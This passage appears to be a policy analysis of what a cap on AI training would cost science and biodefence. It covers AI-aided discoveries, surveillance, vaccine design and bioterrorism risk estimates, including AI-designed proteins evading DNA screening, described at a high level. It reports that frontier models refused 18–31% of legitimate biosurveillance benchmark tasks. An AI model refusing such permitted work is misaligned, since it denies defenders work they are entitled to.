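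Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the discovery was new. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his group says it knew about the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group had not published any of this but had shared some of it with Claude while writing code and manuscripts. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He thinks people probably guided the search more than the word "autonomous" implies. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists cannot see them, and that it knows of no earlier publication.

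The size of the loss depends on who is right in this dispute. If Mestre is right, a cap in 2025 would have delayed the discovery by only some months, until his group published. When a discovery is missed, the world loses the time until someone else makes it, which is hard to know for most discoveries but may be short here.

It is less clear whether a 2025 model could have made the find. Programs that detect repeated DNA have existed for decades, and a 2025 agent told to run one beside every candidate enzyme would probably have flagged this array. Yoon and colleagues were impressed that Claude noticed the repeats without being told to look for them. They trace the behaviour to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. A fair test would give an older model the same brief and number of tokens. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas, whom Recul quotes, thinks such systems are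 good at grunt work "when orchestrated by experts", and points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. In his view, the experts may have mattered more than the version of Claude.

### A treatment idea from a 2025 agent

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, has shown that models from before 2026 could do useful work in biology. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang et al., 2025) describes a group of AI agents, also called Robin, that looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. Robin read the literature and proposed helping certain cells behind the retina to clear away waste. It suggested drugs, researchers tested them on cells in the laboratory, and Robin analysed the results and chose the next experiments. It settled on ripasudil, which Japan had already approved as an eye drop for glaucoma.

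The experiments used only cells in a dish, so they don't show that ripasudil would help a patient. It was also an existing drug from a well-studied class, and an expert could have had the same idea. Still, the agents proposed a treatment and the first experiments supported it. All the models involved were available by spring 2025, so a cap signed at the end of that year would not have prevented any of this work.

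Anthropic's protein binders are a harder case, because both models that designed them date from 2026. Such a design used to take engineers months per target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. However, eWeek reports that people gave Claude specialised design programs and a protocol of about 16,000 words, which is long enough to hold a good deal of an expert's knowledge. Those instructions left less for the model to work out, so an older model with the same protocol might have managed a fair share of the targets.

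### A proof about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). A computer has checked the proof, so readers don't have to trust the model or the company to accept it.

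How much the agents relied on human work is disputed here too. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge, who also relied heavily on AI, released a proof that needs no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed it that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

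A 2025 model would almost certainly have failed at this. In July 2025 the best experimental models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which gifted teenagers attempt in two sittings of four and a half hours each. Those problems are far easier than one that had defeated professionals for decades. Mathematicians would have kept working on the problem under a cap. In September 2025 Buckmaster and colleagues at Google DeepMind used small specialised neural networks to find possible breakdowns in related equations, and such networks would have remained legal. Nobody can tell how many more years that route would have taken.

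A capped world could try to make up for weaker models by running more of them, since MIRI's draft mostly doesn't limit inference. If one attempt finds a proof with probability p, then n independent attempts find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an old model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If the attempts were independent, there would be a 1% chance of at least one success in ten thousand attempts, and a 63% chance in a million. Repeated attempts work unusually well in mathematics because a computer can reject wrong answers with little computation. But attempts by the same model aren't independent, because it tends to get stuck in the same places. If a proof needs an idea that the model never has, extra attempts don't help.

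### How slow steps limit the gain

The cases differ in how much of the work an AI could take over. A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, shows why that matters. Suppose a project normally takes one unit of time, and AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor k. The other work still takes 1 − s, and the faster part now takes s/k, so the whole project speeds up by

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

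If AI does half the work ten times as fast, the work as a whole goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could at most double the overall speed, because the other half would take as long as before.

In laboratory biology, cells need time to grow, and people have to prepare samples and wait for deliveries, so we assume that reading, planning, analysis and writing take up 30% of a project. In mathematics, we assume that AI can speed up 90% of the work and that the rest is choosing problems and understanding the answers. These shares are illustrative because nobody has measured them well.

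| Type of work | Share sped up (s) | Speed-up at k = 10 | Speed-up at k = 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the work | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Laboratory biology | 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

Suppose that models under a cap have k = 10 and baseline models reach k = 100. Biologists under the cap would do about 4% less work than in the baseline, and mathematicians 43% less. If speed were the only difference between old and new models, a cap would therefore harm mathematics far more than laboratory biology.

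Better models can also take on more kinds of task. If a new model raised s, the share of biologists' work that AI speeds up, from 30% to 50%, perhaps by planning experiments so well that biologists needed fewer, their overall speed-up would rise from 1.37 to 1.8. This holds even if k, the speed-up on those tasks, stayed at 10. Biologists without the model would get 25% less done than those who had it. A cap would probably affect biology mostly by keeping s lower.

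Robots could also shorten the laboratory work. If AI speeds up the same 30% of the project tenfold and robots double the speed of another 40%, the total speed-up is 1 / (0.3 + 0.03 + 0.2), or 1.9. That is more than AI alone could give the biologists in the table, however capable the model, and laboratories could still buy robots under a cap on training.

The formula applies to a single project whose steps happen one after another. A group can work on something else while it waits for its cells, so its yearly output may rise by more than the formula gives. The formula also covers only work that people would have done anyway. No team would have paid experts to read the DNA next to thousands of candidate genes, so k has no sensible value for the enzyme search.

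### What researchers' output shows

OpenAI has published the most detailed recent figures on delegated research, all from its own staff. In October 2026, its agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents completed 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that runs models for customers.

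How much a model speeds up research depends on its success rate and on how long people spend handing over tasks and checking results. Suppose that handing over and checking take a tenth of the time a person would need for the task. For the two-to-four-hour tasks, the researcher then spends 0.54 of the old time redoing failures and 0.10 handing over and checking, for a total of 0.64 and a speed-up of 1.6. In March, the total would have been 0.77 + 0.10 = 0.87, a speed-up of 1.15. Seven months of progress therefore let the same people do about 36% more of this work. A cap would have removed the part of that gain that came from better models and left the part that came from better tools and practice.

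This estimate is probably generous. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate and presumably pick ones that suit an agent. The agents also cost money, up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so chemists or ecologists should expect less from agents.

Controlled experiments are a better guide than a company's own records, but they are rare and their results quickly become outdated. In early 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks from their own projects, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved greatly since, so the 19% slowdown is little evidence of AI's effect in 2026. The gap between belief and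 measurement is more worrying, because many claims that AI speeds up science rest on what researchers believe.

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a widely cited study, should not be used in any estimate of research losses. It reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials with the help of AI, but in May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where its author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data.

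### More papers and more knowledge

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by almost 5% as AI spread, apparently because AI draws people towards questions that already have plenty of data.

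We can't tell from these figures what AI caused, because ambitious and well-funded scientists may adopt new tools first. The figures also cover decades of machine learning, mostly with small specialised models that a cap would allow. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It examines about two million preprints for signs of AI-written text and compares authors' output before and after they seemed to start using AI. Output rose by 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the author's background. In papers written with AI, more elaborate writing was a sign of a worse paper, whereas it had previously been a sign of a better one.

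So part of the increase is easier writing, which adds papers without necessarily adding knowledge. The measures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) have a similar weakness. They include lines of code changed and experiments run, and a team can double both while learning nothing new. Biologists made the same complaint about the enzyme search, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. They said that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes when someone works out what the cluster does.

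Counting papers would be a misleading way to estimate the value lost under a cap. Existing models already write fluent English and would stay in use, so the number of papers might hardly fall. The Navier–Stokes proof would add only one or two papers to the count, yet it is the clearest example here of knowledge that a cap signed in 2025 would have delayed. Its practical value is uncertain because engineers were already designing aircraft and pipelines with approximate solutions to the same equations.

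## Losses in vaccine design and pathogen surveillance

A vaccine that comes a year late may miss the epidemic. In an outbreak, the loss from a cap depends on which steps of the response a better AI model could shorten, and by how many days or weeks. Health workers have to notice the outbreak and identify its cause. Researchers then have to design and test a vaccine or drug, and someone has to manufacture it and get it to patients.

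The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested all of these steps. There was no approved vaccine against its cause, Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire virus. By 30 November the country had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI). CEPI funds vaccines against epidemic diseases and wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

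### Warnings from news and clinics

The first sign of an outbreak is often a local news story, an online rumour or a few unusual cases at a clinic. Public health agencies call the collection and checking of such signals epidemic intelligence. It has cut the time to detect an outbreak in Africa from seven days to two, according to a World Health Organization official in ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026). This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of extra staff or better reporting.

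BEACON, a programme at Boston University, gathers informal reports of this kind. CEPI's *Disease X* explains that BEACON now works with VISTA, a tool that ranks emerging viruses by the threat they pose and helps CEPI choose which virus families to prepare for. Language models can already read and sort news in many languages, so a training cap would probably do little harm to this work.

GeneXpert, the test that frontline workers used most in the Ebola outbreak, detects Zaire virus but not Bundibugyo. This substantially delayed the confirmation and isolation of cases, according to IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026), a progress report from the secretariat that tracks the 100-day goal. Clinics needed a test for Bundibugyo, which a better AI model would not have given them.

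### Reading all the genetic material in a sample

A standard PCR test looks for a piece of genetic code that someone chose in advance, so it can miss a new pathogen. Metagenomic sequencing instead covers all the DNA and RNA in a sample, such as sewage or pooled nasal swabs. A laboratory breaks this material into short fragments and reads them, then software compares each fragment with known genomes. The American think tank IFP wants the United States to spend up to $100 million a year on such a system. It estimates, partly from simulations, that swabs from travellers at 20 airports would reveal a new respiratory pathogen before it had infected 0.015% of air travellers.

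Reads that match no known genome are harder to deal with. *Contrastive Deep Learning for Variant Detection in Wastewater Genomic Sequencing* (2025) warns that matching reads to reference genomes may miss new variants that differ greatly from them. But an analyst can't treat every unfamiliar read as a threat, because sewage contains so many. In one large American collection, 41% of reads matched no known organism.

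In *METAGENE-1*, Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues (2025) used that collection to train a model of what ordinary sewage looks like. The model predicts each piece of a fragment from the pieces before it. It predicts familiar material fairly well and material unlike anything in its training data badly, so a high average error can serve as an alarm, even for a pathogen no one has seen before.

METAGENE-1 has about 7 billion parameters and trained on about 370 billion tokens. The rule that gave Evo 2's training compute therefore gives

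6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3.7 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP

The training run used about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 1.6% of MIRI's 10^24 limit, so a developer could use about 64 times as much compute on a successor. Each token covers four or five letters of genetic code, and an inspector who mistakenly counted every letter as a token would get 7 × 10^22 FLOP, still well under the limit. The run would need approval, however, because it exceeds 10^22 FLOP. It also used 32 H100 chips, twice what MIRI would let a laboratory keep outside a monitored facility. At the 40% of peak speed that Liu and colleagues report, the training would have taken about two weeks.

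It is less clear how well the alarm works. Liu and colleagues tested it on 5,000 ordinary sewage reads and on equal numbers of human, mouse and random sequences. The average error was 1.2 on sewage and above 5 on the others, and they set the alarm to go off at 3. They report F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 would mean no missed anomalies and no false alarms. The foreign sequences scored so far above the threshold that nearly all the mistakes must have been false alarms, so these F1 scores imply that the model flagged more than one ordinary read in ten. A typical sewage sample in an American monitoring network yields about a billion pairs of reads, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, so at that rate the alarm would go off more than 100 million times per sample.

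In another test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned METAGENE-1 to pick out reads from viruses that infect humans. It scored 93 out of 100, against 88 for the next best DNA model. But conventional software had supplied the correct answers, so the test could not show whether METAGENE-1 finds viruses that the software misses.

SecureBio, the nonprofit that analyses much of the network's data, has mostly taken a narrower approach, checking for known pathogens and for signs that someone has engineered a virus. The group, then called NAO, reported that an early version of its engineering check searched 35 billion pairs of reads and raised 14 alerts. Reviewers quickly dismissed 13, and the other was a known engineered sequence derived from HIV. The number of alerts was manageable and the check did not need a large AI model, but a natural virus that nobody has seen would not trigger it.

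### Deciding which flags matter

IFP imagines a system with three kinds of AI. One model scans billions of sequencing reads and flags a few hundred, and another predicts the shapes of the proteins they encode. An agent then investigates the results and alerts a person if a protein resembles, say, the one that influenza uses to enter cells. Judging by METAGENE-1 and AlphaFold, the first two would fit easily under MIRI's cap. The agent would be a general-purpose frontier model, and a cap would stop it from improving much.

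SecureBio already uses frontier models to help review the sequencing reads that its surveillance flags. As its data grew, its experts risked having more flagged reads than they could check. It gives the models the flagged reads, a search tool and clear written criteria, and they deal with the obvious cases. SecureBio (2026) reports that this has reduced the human workload by about 80%. At that rate, the same staff could handle five times as many flags as they could without the models. If a better model could safely clear 95%, they could handle twenty times as many. A cap would let SecureBio keep the fivefold gain but would delay or prevent the larger one.

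Current agents do much worse when nobody gives them criteria. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) gave agents raw sequencing data and 100 questions that a human analyst might face, without telling them which analysis to run. The best combinations of model and software answered about half correctly. On tasks that required noticing something unexpected, the average score was only 20%. The agents often ran the right analysis, found a small amount of a dangerous organism and dismissed it as background.

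Better models might fix this, since it is a failure of judgement, but the benchmark shows little sign of that so far. With the same software, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50.2%, the older Opus 4.7 scored 49.6% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 48.6%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, and developers have released stronger models since. Refusals may be a bigger obstacle for now. Anthropic's models declined between 18% and 31% of the tasks, presumably because questions about pathogens trigger their safeguards. OpenAI's models declined 27–29% with one set of software and 8–9% of the same tasks with another. Developers could reduce refusals without training a new model.

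Small models can also help to characterise what is in a sample. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) trained tiny classifiers on the internal signals of the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, without changing the model itself, to recognise antibiotic resistance genes in bacteria. Given one resistance gene and one other gene, the better classifier ranked the resistance gene higher about 98% of the time. The project, which began at a hackathon, used genes from bacteria in chicken guts and on human skin. Existing software could already label all the resistance genes, so it is not yet known how well the method works on new ones.

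The largest gains in detection speed will probably come from couriers and laboratory work, and a training cap would not prevent them. In September 2025 the network collected a sewage sample in Illinois that contained measles, and its analysis found the virus 19 days later, CIDRAP reports. Detection now usually takes about 14 days, and the record is seven. The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio $17.2 million to cut the usual time to three days, and SecureBio expects most of the improvement to come from logistics and operations, with little new research. If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak 11 days sooner reduces the number of people infected by then by a factor of 2^(11/5), or about 4.6.

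Someone also has to act on a warning. In the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026), an interviewee says the technology is ahead of what health departments have the money and expertise to manage. A more capable AI assistant might help an official interpret an ambiguous result, but it could not supply the staff or authority to respond.

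### Designing a vaccine

A vaccine shows the immune system an antigen, usually a protein from the surface of a virus, so that the body learns to recognise it. The natural protein is often a poor choice because it is unstable and can change shape before the immune system can respond to it. Designers search for mutations that hold it in the right shape and expose the parts that antibodies should bind to.

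One computationally designed vaccine has already been approved. SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine from the South Korean company SK bioscience and the University of Washington, attaches part of the coronavirus's spike protein to a tiny artificial particle. Its designers built the particle with Rosetta, the physics-based program, which needs no large training run. In a phase 3 trial of about 4,000 adults, SKYCovione produced roughly three times the level of neutralising antibodies that AstraZeneca's vaccine did, but the trial did not establish that it prevents more disease. South Korea approved SKYCovione in June 2022, almost two and a half years after scientists published the virus's genome. By then, most South Koreans had already had another vaccine.

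AI has since made the design step much faster. CEPI-backed scientists took three months to design a stable antigen for Lassa virus, according to CEPI's *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design*. They then took three weeks for Junín, a virus in the same family, because they reused what they had learned. They now have designs for 15 viruses in the family and expect to design an antigen for a new member in days or hours.

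Most of the possible time saving for this family has therefore already happened. Cutting design from three months to three weeks saved about 70 days, and eliminating the remaining three weeks could save only 21 more. A much better model would help most with a virus from a family that nobody has prepared for, where it might save most of the three months. CEPI is doing the same groundwork for other families, including Nipah virus's, and each family it finishes reduces the time a cap could add to vaccine design.

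A virus can also change after people have made a vaccine against it. To forecast whether a mutation will help the virus escape immunity, researchers need to predict whether the virus would still work and whether existing antibodies would still recognise it. Models learn to predict the first from the sequences of viruses that have survived in nature, and the second from laboratory measurements of how antibodies bind to mutated proteins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers used protein language models in this way during the COVID-19 pandemic.

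CEPI's scientists have applied the idea to H5N1 bird flu. The strain now killing birds probably won't be the one that starts a human pandemic, so they designed antigens for strains that might evolve from it. CEPI describes the designs as more stable and more effective than the natural proteins, but people's immune systems may not respond as predicted from laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe separate work in which researchers fine-tuned an existing protein model on stability measurements and used it to produce H5N1 proteins that proved stable in the laboratory.

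These tools depend heavily on good data about particular viruses. Epoch AI found 38 biology models trained on GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Like other specialised biology models, nearly all of these tools would stay legal under a cap. For a virus with few known sequences, collecting more samples would probably help more than a larger training run.

### The 100-day goal in a real outbreak

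The Bundibugyo outbreak shows how much speeding up vaccine design could contribute to the whole response. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 17 May 2026. Oxford University's CEPI-funded vaccine then moved through development faster than almost any before it.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Day |
|---|---|---|
| International emergency declared | 17 May | 0 |
| CEPI awards its first vaccine contracts | By 31 May | 14 |
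| First human trial of Oxford's vaccine opens | 13 July | 57 |
| No vaccine approved by the target date | 25 August | 100 |
| Efficacy trial begins with Ervebo, a vaccine for Zaire virus | 26 October | 162 |
| Oxford's vaccine enters the efficacy trial | 30 November | 197 |

The vaccine went from concept to clinical testing in eight weeks (Xinhua, *First volunteer vaccinated in world's first Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine trial*, 2026). The Serum Institute of India took 14 of those days to make the active ingredient (Lurie and Kelland, *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, 2026). That leaves six weeks for design, laboratory and animal tests, quality checks and permission to start the trial. Even if design took all six weeks, an AI that did it instantly would have moved the start of the efficacy test only from day 197 to day 155.

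The real saving would have been much smaller, because there was little to design. The first candidates combined existing delivery systems with key parts of the virus, according to CEPI's *Three vaccine designs in the race to contain Bundibugyo Ebola*. Oxford reused the technology from its COVID-19 vaccine.

Ervebo was already licensed against Zaire virus, so it needed no design work or first safety trial, yet it entered the efficacy trial only 35 days before Oxford's vaccine. This suggests that creating a new vaccine added about five weeks, and that preparing the trial took much of the remaining time before it began. However, Ervebo may have had delays of its own, since it targets a different virus.

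Those weeks are a small share of the timeline, but a model that removed even one of them could save many lives in an outbreak of this size. Deaths averaged more than 200 a week over the 197 days. No vaccine would have prevented all of them, and it is still unknown whether Oxford's works.

The Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses by the time the efficacy test began, so manufacturing was not the main delay here. Lurie and Kelland credit the speed to earlier investment in the vaccine technology and to CEPI's long relationships with its partners. In a pandemic the world would need billions of doses, and factories could become the bottleneck. CEPI has been building capacity for that, including through an arrangement with Samsung Biologics for up to 50 million doses, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *AI seen as key to success of CEPI’s regional vaccine manufacturing strategy*.

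General-purpose AI could help more with the trials, at least with the paperwork. *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials* (Wairimu, 2026) describes a study that CEPI and the health nonprofit PATH began in late 2025 on whether AI could speed up the writing of trial protocols. Existing models can draft such documents and would remain available under a cap, but they cannot recruit volunteers in a conflict zone or make an immune response develop sooner.

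Delivery depends even less on AI. The Congolese trial vaccinates the contacts of confirmed patients, so health workers must first find the patients and trace their contacts. At day 100, Lurie and Kelland judged surveillance and contact tracing far too weak for an effective vaccine rollout. CEPI was also asking for $128 million in emergency funding to avoid delaying the later trials. More money and health workers would probably have saved more days in this outbreak than a better AI model.

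### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply sequences that could help someone build a biological weapon. Many check each order against a list of known dangerous sequences. Chan and colleagues explain that AI can now design proteins that do much the same job as natural ones but have quite different sequences, so these checks may miss them.

A team led by Microsoft researchers tested this problem and published the results in *Science* in October 2025. The team used AI to design altered versions of known proteins of concern and ran them through several screening programs, some of which missed many of the versions. It privately warned the programs' developers and worked with them on a patch, after which the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team did not make any of the proteins, so it could not establish how many would have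 been dangerous. The work used specialised protein tools, which a cap like MIRI's would mostly allow, and did not depend on a frontier model.

The next generation of screening may depend on a frontier model. Fourth Eon Biosecurity tries to predict what an ordered sequence would do, rather than only checking what it resembles. It is testing GPT-Rosalind, a frontier model that OpenAI built for the life sciences, to analyse sequences and write detailed threat assessments. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that SecureDNA, another screening organisation, also uses the model. There is no published measurement yet of how many more dangerous orders either organisation catches by using it.

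### Which biodefence programmes need frontier models

AI companies have begun to pay for defences against biological threats, partly because they worry that their own models could help attackers. OpenAI invested $30 million in the threat-detection company Valthos in October 2025 and $15 million in Red Queen Bio a month later, according to the Miami Herald. In May 2026, OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives approved developers sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind. Governments have mostly paid for sampling and sequencing. The UK Health Security Agency began a programme in August 2025 to develop methods for finding pathogens in sewage, and the proposed American Biothreat Radar would aim to detect new pathogens within 24 hours.

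| Programme | What it provides | Dependence on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Rosalind Biodefense (OpenAI) | Access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted defenders | Complete |
| Pandemic Preparedness Engine (CEPI, planned) | An AI assistant for vaccine developers | Probably high |
| SecureBio's three-day warning system | Faster sampling, sequencing and analysis | Partial, for reviewing flags |
| Biothreat Radar (United States, proposed) | Sequencing of samples from travellers and patients | Low at first |
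| UK sewage programme | New methods for detecting pathogens | Low |

The programmes that depend most on frontier models also have the least evidence so far. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining how the tools can help scientists choose better drug and vaccine candidates. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to add GPT-Rosalind to its protein-engineering system. CEPI also has access, but has not reported how many days the model saved in the Ebola outbreak. These plans are reasonable for a model released in April 2026, but an analyst can't yet use them to estimate what its successors would add.

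Under a cap, all these groups could keep using GPT-Rosalind. Its training data would not include a virus that appeared later, though users could put the new genome and the latest papers in a prompt. The groups would lose access to more capable successors, and an exemption for biodefence might not cover those models. GPT-Rosalind is a general reasoning model adapted to biology, so it is much closer to the kind of medical AI that worries MIRI than to a sequence model like METAGENE-1.

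## Whether a cap could raise the total biological risk

Some people support a training cap partly because it could make biological attacks less likely. But a cap would also delay better tools for spotting outbreaks and designing vaccines, which help whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. A cap could therefore prevent some attacks and still increase the total harm from disease. Whether it would depends on how many attacks it prevents, how much worse it makes each outbreak, and how much of the expected harm comes from attacks.

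### A simple model

Let *a* be the share by which a cap lowers the yearly probability of an attack, and *d* the share by which it raises the damage of any outbreak. The expected loss from attacks is their probability times their damage, so the cap multiplies it by

(1 − a)(1 + d)

The cap increases losses from attacks only if *d* exceeds *a* / (1 − *a*). If it prevents 20% of attacks, the damage from each outbreak has to rise by more than 25%. If it prevents half of them, the damage has to more than double.

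Natural outbreaks and accidents make the test much harder to pass, because the cap makes them worse without making them rarer. If A is the expected loss from attacks without a cap and N the expected loss from everything else, the total under the cap is

(1 + d) × [(1 − a)A + N]

With purely illustrative values of A = 40, N = 60 and *d* = 10%, a cap that prevents 20% of attacks raises the total from 100 to 1.1 × (32 + 60), or 101.2. The loss from attacks falls from 40 to 35.2, but the loss from other outbreaks rises from 60 to 66. A cap that prevents 30% of attacks lowers the total to 96.8. The cap breaks even when *a* is about 23%.

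If *s* is the share of the total that comes from attacks, the general break-even point is

a = d / [s(1 + d)]

If *d* is 10% and attacks make up less than about 9% of the total, even a cap that stopped every attack would do more harm than good. People usually argue about *a*, but *s* matters just as much.

### How much of the danger comes from attacks

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the research nonprofit GovAI, gives the most explicit estimate. It covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. Righetti multiplied rough figures for how many people have the skills, how many would try, how many would escape detection, and how often an attack would spread. He put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year, and the expected deaths at 2,000 a year, if attackers got no further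 help from AI. He estimated that these figures would rise to 1.0% and 14,000 if AI could coach people through the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added new safeguards. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the work, and their median estimate of expected deaths in the second case was lower, at 8,000 a year.

Righetti's central estimate of 14,000 is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. It rises to 50,000 if AI also helps people discover dangerous viruses.

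For comparison, suppose natural pandemics kill 15 million people once every 50 years, or 300,000 a year on average. For a cap that prevents half of all attacks, the last column of the table shows how much worse the cap could make outbreaks before it did net harm.

| Yearly deaths from attacks without a cap | Share of all expected deaths | Highest *d* at which the cap still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 (central estimate) | 4% | 2.3% |
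| 50,000 (AI also helps discover viruses) | 14% | 7.7% |
| 305,000 (top of the range) | 50% | 34% |

These shares are probably too low, because Righetti left out states and large organised groups. The figure for natural pathogens is uncertain too, though forecasters disagree about it less. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters put the risk of a catastrophe from a natural pathogen by 2100 at 1% and biological-risk experts put it at 0.85%. On the tournament's other questions about biological catastrophe and extinction, the experts gave higher risks than the superforecasters, and the gap was wider.

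### How many attacks a cap could prevent

A cap can remove only the risk that future models would add, so *a* depends on how much help people can already get from existing models. In Righetti's central case, AI raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. If existing models contributed nothing to that increase and a cap blocked all of it, *a* would be 86%. If existing models already supplied half the increase and the cap blocked the rest, *a* would be 43%. If they already supplied all of it, *a* would be zero.

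The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. After eight weeks, 5.2% of those with language models had completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

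If the groups were equal in size, those percentages correspond to about four people in one and five in the other. With numbers that small, the real effect could be anywhere from a large reduction to nearly a tripling. The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned ordinary novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out moderate help.

For work on a computer, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Existing models therefore already provide much of this help, and a cap would not remove it.

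In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths, and 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. If a cap kept the risk at 0.3%, *a* would be 80%. But one of those abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* reports that models from three companies already outperform human experts on such a test. If the experts were right about the effect of that ability, part of the increase has already happened.

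They may have been too pessimistic, however. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the laboratory trial's results before they came out. The median forecaster expected 27% of the group with language models to succeed, about five times the true figure, and virologists were the furthest off. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimate was 0.7% if a new trial showed language models raising the success rate from 5% to 25%, and 0.3% if it showed no such difference. A cap that prevented that rise in the success rate would have an *a* of 57%. But the forecasters don't expect the rise soon, since their median forecast for the success rate with language models is 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Their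 outbreak estimates also include accidental releases, which a cap might affect differently.

The developers' own tests suggest that skilled users get more out of the models than novices do. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Its September system card for Mythos 5.1 treats the model as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, but not as a substitute for the few specialists who could develop new ones. Biologists gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Those who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5, so they detected little gain from a few months of progress. The model rarely produced new ideas, and users without expertise tended to miss its mistakes. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* notes that Anthropic's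 conclusion depends heavily on evaluations run by people, which outsiders would find hard to repeat.

Chan and colleagues argue that a lone attacker mainly gains information from AI and still has to do the physical work, whereas an organised group can pool its skills to use that information. States gain less in relative terms because they already have experts, but a small improvement in their capabilities could matter more. A cap would therefore reduce the risk from lone novices least in the near term, although much of the public debate concerns them.

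### Small biology tools and the agents that run them

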